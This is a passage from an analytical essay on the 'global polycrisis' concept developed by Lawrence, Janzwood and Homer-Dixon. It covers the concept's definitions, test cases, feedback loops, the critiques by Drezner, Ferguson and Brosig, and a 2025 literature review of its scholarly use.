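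The support for these links is uneven. The war's effect on energy and food is easy to trace. Habitat disruption makes new pandemics more likely in general, but that doesn't show that it caused Covid. None of the links connects the pandemic directly to the invasion. The two are connected mainly through the world economy, where both pushed up prices. This satisfies the revised definition if the economic trouble counts as a crisis in its own right, since the pandemic helped to start it and the war made it worse. Lawrence and colleagues themselves call the world's current crises "certainly interconnected, although exactly how remains unclear".

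Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon draw the example as a map of stresses, triggers and crises joined by arrows. The pandemic affects many other things on the map, while inflation is especially exposed to their effects. The World Economic Forum had published similar maps since 2007, but the authors object that the links in those maps show only which risks business leaders and experts expect to appear together. Their own arrows represent causal links, which are more informative but harder to establish. Counting arrows also has a weakness, because splitting "inflation" into food, fuel and rent changes the result.

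The map runs from left to right through time, so it can't show feedback loops. The authors illustrate those with a second example, which is partly a forecast. Economic turmoil helps populist leaders gain power and weaken the rule of law. These leaders cut their countries' ties with the world economy, which usually deepens the turmoil, and then blame foreigners or internal enemies for it. The authors think this loop has already operated in countries as different as Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka. They suggest that such governments could also weaken cooperation on climate change in the coming decades. Extreme weather would then drive migration, which would strengthen nationalism in the countries that receive the migrants. The authors stress that none of this is inevitable. Critics doubt that such feedbacks are as common or as harmful as the theory implies.

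### Testing the definition

If an earthquake and a bank failure happen on different continents in the same year and neither changes the other's course, they are not a polycrisis. In practice, few large crises are wholly unrelated, since they may compete for the same aid budgets or political attention. Applying the definition therefore requires some judgement about which effects are too small to matter.

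A banking crisis that stays within finance also does not meet the definition, because only one system is in crisis, even if the crisis spreads from bank to bank until the whole financial system breaks down. The number of systems in crisis depends on how the systems are divided, and Lawrence and colleagues refer in some places to a global financial system and in others to a global economic system. A banking crisis that causes a deep recession involves two systems if finance is separate from the rest of the economy, but only one if finance is part of it.

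The hardest case is two crises that share a cause but do not affect each other. Suppose a drought ruins harvests and shuts down hydroelectric dams, causing a food shortage and power cuts, and neither affects the other. The 2024 article lists common stresses and common triggers among the ways crises become linked, which suggests that this could be a polycrisis. But if the crises would do 10 and 6 units of harm separately, they do 16 together, so they lack the joint harm that the authors require, which is harm beyond the sum of the two. Joint harm is the better test because the authors hold that the crises in a polycrisis "must be addressed as a whole". A shared cause explains why two crises arrive together, but policymakers could still deal with each separately.

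### Systemic, catastrophic and existential risk

Lawrence and colleagues distinguish a systemic risk from a polycrisis in two ways besides the contrast between possible and actual harm. A systemic risk generally arises from one or two systems, while a polycrisis comes from interactions among several. Writers on systemic risk also stress the complexity of the risks, whereas Lawrence and colleagues stress the complexity of the systems that produce them. The contrast between possible and actual harm is still the clearest dividing line. The number of systems is a weak one because a footnote in the paper allows a polycrisis to involve only two.

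Catastrophic and existential risks differ from a polycrisis mainly in severity. The 2024 article describes a catastrophic risk as an event that kills 10 to 25 percent of humanity or brings down civilization. An existential risk would wipe out humanity. A polycrisis could become this severe but doesn't have to. It must involve more than one crisis, whereas a catastrophic or existential risk can come from a single event.

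The Cascade Institute has since changed how it describes the harm. Its *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) still referred to humanity's prospects, but its programme page now defines a global polycrisis as entangled crises that "cause major human harm". The page credits this wording to the 2024 article, but the article uses the older phrase. The new wording fits the authors' definition of a crisis better, because researchers can look for harm that has already happened without forecasting humanity's future. However, "major" is no more exact than "significantly", and the new wording omits the long-term damage that was central to the April definition.

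## Objections, replies and later scholarly use

The word's fame drew critics, and by June 2023 the Cascade Institute was acknowledging "broad criticism" in *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis*, a working paper that grew into the 2024 article. Most critics were arguing with Tooze or against the Davos buzzword, but the political scientist Daniel Drezner quoted the revised version and criticised it directly.

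The paper has a good answer to the complaint that the word is empty. In Unpopular Front's *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet?*, a newsletter post about Tooze, the writer suspected that the word was "the avoidance of conceptualization altogether", a fancy way of saying that a lot was going on, though he added that this might be too harsh. The revised definition excludes crises that happen together without affecting each other, however bad they are.

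### Is any of it new?

At Davos in January 2023, the historian Niall Ferguson called the polycrisis a "mirage" and described the world's troubles as "just history happening". The commentator Andreas Kluth also saw nothing fundamentally new, and wanted people to go back to dealing with crises one at a time.

Both critics were attacking the word "polycrisis". Ferguson's objection doesn't apply to the paper's definition, which doesn't require novelty, and Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon count the oil shocks of the 1970s as a polycrisis. But they also claim that the present situation is unprecedented, both in how densely the world's systems are connected and in how much pressure people put on the natural ones. Ferguson's objection does apply to that claim.

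Homer-Dixon, in *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, an article for Vox in October 2023, defended it with four measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Energy use | Up sixfold since 1950 |
| Earth's energy balance | At least 0.9 watts per square metre more arriving than leaving |
| Human population | From 2 billion in about 1925 to 8 billion, with a mass of almost 400 million tonnes |
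| Connectivity | Air freight up sixfold from 1980 to 2020, and the value of goods trade up twelvefold from 1980 to 2022 |

The trade figure is in current prices, so part of the rise is inflation. But Homer-Dixon's figure for air travel, a near-tripling of passengers between 1980 and 2020, understates the change because the pandemic grounded most flights in 2020. Overall, it is hard to dispute that humanity is more numerous, is more connected and puts more strain on the planet than ever before.

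It doesn't follow from these four measures that crises now amplify one another more than they used to. Three of them describe the size of human activity and its effect on the planet. Only connectivity directly concerns how crises spread, and Homer-Dixon offers a telling comparison on that point: cholera took years to travel around the world in the 19th century, influenza took months in 1918, and a new pathogen now takes weeks.

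A group of researchers who compare present and past crises reached a similar view in 2025. They think the closest precedent is the age of the Black Death, when plague spread along trade routes across Europe and Asia while an unstable climate caused famines. But the Americas were cut off from these events, and the climate stress was natural and eventually passed. The late Roman Republic had civil wars and extreme inequality, but the group doesn't count it as a polycrisis because the turmoil stayed largely within Rome and the climate was favourable.

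Lawrence took a middle position in 2024. He cited a database by Daniel Hoyer and colleagues of 150 cases in which past societies faced several crises, with outcomes ranging from collapse to successful reform. If those cases are comparable with the present, researchers can learn from them. Lähde thinks they mostly aren't, and calls our ability to learn from history "negligible". Anyone who stresses the novelty of the present situation therefore faces a difficulty, because a situation with fewer precedents offers less evidence about how it will develop.

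### Do the harmful feedback loops exist?

Drezner had more sympathy for the concept than Ferguson did. He wrote in his newsletter, introducing his January 2023 Vox article, that the concept's proponents were "trying to get at something more than just history happening". He accepted that a more connected world might be vulnerable to a connected catastrophe. But he thought some of the argument repeated the 1970s fear that a growing population would exhaust its resources, and that much of the rest was simply about climate change. He also objected that the theory depends on "powerful negative feedback effects that may not actually exist".

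Drezner's phrase "negative feedback" is confusing because in systems theory it means a loop that counteracts a change. In context, he clearly means the opposite, a harmful loop in which crises keep making one another worse. Asher Miller, the director of the Post Carbon Institute, quotes Drezner's Vox article at length in Resilience's *Is “Polycrisis” the Right Word for Our Times?* (2023). In the quoted text, Drezner describes "catastrophic negative feedback effects" that spread failure from system to system. He illustrates the idea with a passage from the revised version, in which one crisis "makes a second more likely and deepens their overall harms". *What is this era of calamity we’re in?* (2025), a Guardian article reposted on e-mc2.gr, later explains that overlapping crises don't always have bad results. This is true, but it's a weaker objection than Drezner's.

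Drezner borrowed part of his case from the economist Noah Smith, who had argued against Tooze that the world economy and political system are "full of mechanisms that push back against shocks". The standard example is the price mechanism, in which a shortage raises prices, so buyers use less and producers make more. Drezner pointed out that the 2021 shortages of container ships and computer chips had turned into gluts, and that inflation was falling. Inflation continued to fall in most rich countries during 2023.

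An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a crisis does 10 units of harm, and a loop through other systems brings some of that harm back. If every trip around the loop does a fraction *g* of the harm of the trip before, and *g* is less than 1, the total is:

10 + 10*g* + 10*g*² + … = 10 / (1 − *g*)

With *g* at one half, the loop doubles the harm from 10 to 20. With *g* at one tenth, the total is about 11. If *g* is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something breaks the loop. Drezner and Smith can be read as saying that markets and governments usually keep *g* small. Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon think it is often large, but neither side offered an estimate of it.

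Homer-Dixon replied by explaining why failures spread. A field of genetically identical corn is vulnerable to blight because the plants stand close together and share the same weaknesses. He argues that finance, manufacturing, software and food production have become vulnerable in the same way because they are highly connected and increasingly standardised. His evidence includes the pandemic's disruption of supply chains, which fed inflation, and ransomware attacks that exploit widely used software to disrupt hospitals and energy networks. He also expects extreme weather to hit several major grain-growing regions at once.

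This explains well how trouble spreads, but it only partly answers Drezner. A cascade is not yet a feedback loop, because its effects don't return to the crisis that started it. Drezner also counts the supply-chain disruption among the cases in which the world recovered rather well.

Miller replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who argued that complex societies solve problems by becoming more complex, which works for a while but leaves them less able to cope later. If Tainter is right, a quick recovery in 2022 proves little. But no quick recovery could count against this argument, so it needs separate evidence that societies' capacity to cope is shrinking.

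Some scholars who use the concept share Drezner's doubt. The international relations scholar Malte Brosig (2025), in *How do crises spread?*, suspects that polycrisis research may overemphasise loops that make crises worse, because crises that don't spread attract little interest. He notes that a major 2023 report on climate tipping points called chains of tipping points possible but "currently highly uncertain". Brosig also describes the war in Ukraine, climate change and Covid, the paper's main example, as "only loosely connected" crises that arose largely separately and then began to reinforce one another.

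Lawrence has conceded that the diagrams in the 2024 article show only self-reinforcing feedbacks, and he called adding the stabilizing ones "the next step". Without them, the diagrams can show how a polycrisis might grow but not whether it will.

### Fatalism

Drezner also complained that the paper reads "as though the polycrisis has already happened" and that its charts make it seem that little can be done. He feared this would leave readers feeling helpless, and compared it to what the economist Albert Hirschman called the futility thesis, the belief that it is too late to act.

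He was right about the revised version, which requires harm that is already under way. But saying that a crisis has begun doesn't imply that nobody can stop it. The charts probably do more to make the situation look hopeless, because they show trouble spreading and nothing counteracting it.

In 2024, Lawrence sorted opinions on whether the world is in a global polycrisis into three groups. He and his co-authors think it is, and that the polycrisis is getting worse. The World Economic Forum, which said in January 2023 that the world was "on the brink" of one, treats it as a future danger. Ferguson and Smith think there is no polycrisis now and that none is coming. Part of this disagreement is verbal, because the Forum defines a polycrisis in terms of risks, while Lawrence and his co-authors define it in terms of crises. The two groups could therefore agree about every event and still give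 different answers. The dispute with Smith is about facts, since he doubts that the connections between crises are as strong or as harmful as Lawrence and his co-authors believe.

Homer-Dixon insisted that his account "isn't a counsel of despair" and called for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, travel restrictions as a regular response to new viruses, and tax incentives and regulations to make food supplies, software and financial instruments more varied. Emission cuts and travel restrictions would make sense without the concept of a polycrisis. Encouraging variety follows more directly from the theory, because it could stop one fault from disabling everything at once. It would also sacrifice some of the savings that led companies to standardise.

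Miller shared Drezner's worry about fatalism but thought people could act effectively only once they understood how serious their situation was. Neither writer tested these claims about how readers react.

### Power, capitalism and the global South

Critics on the left think the word "polycrisis" hides who is responsible. The development scholar Güney Işıkara argued in 2022 that such terms, with their emphasis on complexity, conceal "the culprit, namely the totality of capitalist relations". Işıkara was criticizing the word in general, but the objection also fits the paper, because its account of stresses, triggers and systems has no obvious place for the people who make decisions or profit from them.

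Lawrence replied that this view of capitalism may be too sweeping to explain so many different crises. But he wrote that critics were "correct to be concerned" about power, and agreed that blaming "the system" can hide particular people's actions and interests and make events look inevitable. He argued that systems thinking, done well, helps to explain power. In his account, powerful people shape the rules of trade or finance to suit themselves, and the resulting systems grow beyond anyone's control and then influence who can become powerful.

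One of Lawrence's examples supports this. During Canada's record wildfire season of 2023, several politicians blamed the fires entirely on lightning and careless campers, which Lawrence calls "trigger fixation". By ignoring the stress that had made the forests so dry, they avoided responsibility for their climate policies. Distinguishing the stress from the trigger makes it easier to see who was evading blame.

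Another of Lawrence's examples illustrates the critics' concern. He describes the large movement of Syrian refugees into Europe in the mid-2010s as the trigger of a crisis in the world's migration system. He lists global inequality and European xenophobia among the stresses, and admits that the description is debatable. But he still treats the refugees as the trigger, when an analyst could just as well have chosen the war or the decisions of governments that closed their borders.

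The definition of a crisis raises a similar problem for the global South because it leaves out the harm that a stable system does in normal operation. Lawrence counts the "crippling international debts" of many newly independent countries as harm of this kind. Such debts could count as a stress, but a country could suffer from them for decades without being in crisis. Lawrence acknowledges that any definition of "crisis" affects whose problems get attention. He also says that the 2024 article "merely hints" at the politics of global crises, so his answer is still mostly a plan.

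The wider literature does discuss capitalism. In their systematic review of 59 publications, Rakowski and colleagues found that scholars named the prevailing economic system far more often than any other underlying cause, apart from the crises themselves. At least 11 publications took an anti-capitalist, anti-globalist or Marxist view, and none was clearly libertarian or pro-capitalist. The global South has received less attention. Only ten publications identified the regions or groups that suffer most now, and none examined the question in depth.

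### How global must a polycrisis be?

Brosig calls the definition's requirement of global scale "a high qualifying condition" and points out that crises can also be linked below the global level. A debt crisis, a drought and a civil war could devastate several neighbouring countries without involving a worldwide system.

Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon can reply that they define a *global* polycrisis and leave room for smaller ones. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon gave these a separate row in their table, and the revised version mentions the collapse of Bronze Age societies. The objection is therefore more about emphasis than logic, but emphasis affects research. Rakowski and colleagues left out local and regional polycrises, and limited scale was a reason for excluding 35 of the publications they read in full.

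Other scholars have avoided the problem by using scale to describe polycrises instead of to define them. Liu and Renn quote a 2024 definition by Eric Helleiner, who calls a polycrisis a cluster of distinct crises that tend to reinforce one another. Helleiner sorts polycrises into types by their extent in space and time, among other things. This approach drops the paper's threshold of harm to humanity, but it makes regional cases easy to include and compare.

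Brosig raises a more basic objection, that researchers have not said how strongly crises must be connected to count as a polycrisis. "What Is a Global Polycrisis?" doesn't specify this either, and the problem is the same at any scale.

### What the 2025 review found

The best evidence on how scholars use the concept comes from a review by Rakowski and colleagues. In May 2024 they found 102 publications that mentioned "polycrisis" and collected 41 related terms from them, such as "multiple crises". They then searched for all of these terms and found 2,299 publications. They kept those that dealt with the world as a whole, covered at least three global crises, and analysed the crises or their causes. This left 49 papers, and they added ten books chosen partly by a vote among themselves. Three-quarters of the 59 publications had appeared since 2022.

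Only 22 of the 59 defined or described a polycrisis. The reviewers counted the features that these descriptions had in common:

| Feature | Descriptions, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Several crises | 16 |
| Crises entangled with one another | 14 |
| Combined or cascading effects | 11 |
| Crises explicitly simultaneous | 6 |

From these they built their own definition, in which several crises occur together and are "causally entangled", and their effects combine and spread across multiple systems, "degrading humanity's prospects". This is very close to the revised definition, which also includes causal entanglement, multiple systems and humanity's prospects.

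The review establishes that the paper's vocabulary had spread, but the match is weaker evidence of agreement among scholars. Rakowski and colleagues describe the revised version as one of the most influential sources, so some of the later definitions probably repeat it. The review's own wording also goes beyond what most scholars had written. Only half of the descriptions mentioned combined or cascading effects, and about a quarter explicitly said the crises were simultaneous.

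The paper's idea of a crisis had not spread nearly as far. Lawrence and colleagues define a crisis as sudden, but most of the crises in the literature reviewed were slow processes. Climate change appeared most often, in 51 publications, and inequality appeared in 28. Both are stresses in the 2024 article's terms. A scholar who calls inequality and climate change "causally entangled crises" is therefore using the paper's phrase with a different meaning.

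The reviewers also concluded that scholars widely agree on entanglement but have "rarely investigated" it. Most of the publications described the links between crises in narrative form. A handful mapped them, and only one, the book *Earth for All*, used a computer model of how the systems affect one another over time. Few considered that one crisis might relieve another, as when Covid briefly reduced greenhouse gas emissions.

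This finding is limited because the review only included studies of at least three crises. It would have excluded even a careful study of a single link, such as the effect of drought on food prices, yet such studies supply much of the evidence for entanglement. Brosig suggests that researchers examine many pairs of crises to learn when trouble spreads from one to the other. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon thought that two interacting risks didn't need a new concept, but researchers may do best to start by measuring pairs.

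Brosig proposes several hypotheses for others to test, including that crises should spread more easily when one system depends on another to function and when the receiving system is already fragile. He observes that the 2008 financial crisis spread especially fast to countries with lightly regulated finance.

### Adopting and amending the definition

Liu and Renn quote the revised definition in full and build on it, but this is not independent support, since Renn co-wrote the 2024 article. They apply the concept mainly to risk assessment. Conventional assessment takes one hazard at a time, estimates who is exposed to it and calculates the likely damage. They argue that this fails when several hazards interact, because the damage from one changes how vulnerable people are to the next.

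Liu and Renn also broaden the definition slightly to include crises that coincide without causing one another, as long as their effects interact. A flood and an unrelated banking crisis might qualify if the banks' troubles left no money for rebuilding. This fits the revised definition, which requires crises to become entangled but not to start out entangled.

The group that compared the present with the Black Death made a larger change. They accept causal entanglement and the distinction between stresses and triggers, but define a crisis as a period of high and usually rising risk that calls for urgent decisions, which makes the Cuban Missile Crisis a crisis again. They want the term to apply while governments can still prevent the worst, so that it can again serve as an early warning. But this definition also brings back the April version's confusion between a danger and a catastrophe.

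The same group doubts that equilibrium, the ball resting in its basin, is a good model for societies that are always changing. The group also gives more weight to trust, arguing that distrust of health authorities during the pandemic weakened the response, which worsened the damage and reduced trust further. This is a self-reinforcing loop of the kind Drezner doubted, and researchers could test it by comparing countries with different levels of trust.

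Later authors don't always distinguish between the 2022 paper and the 2024 article, or between the paper's two versions. Three of the 2025 works divide the credit as follows:

| Work | Credits the 2022 paper with | Credits the 2024 article with |
|---|---|---|
| Rakowski and colleagues | The phrase about humanity's prospects | Stresses and triggers |
| Liu and Renn | The definition, and the contrast with systemic risk | The difference between effects within and between systems |
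| Brosig | The idea that linked crises can affect one another (April version) | The definition |

Brosig still cited the April version about three years after it appeared. He cited it for a point about crises, although it defines a polycrisis in terms of risks. He and the group that amended the definition both credit it to the 2024 article. A count of citations to the 2022 paper would therefore miss some works that use its definition.
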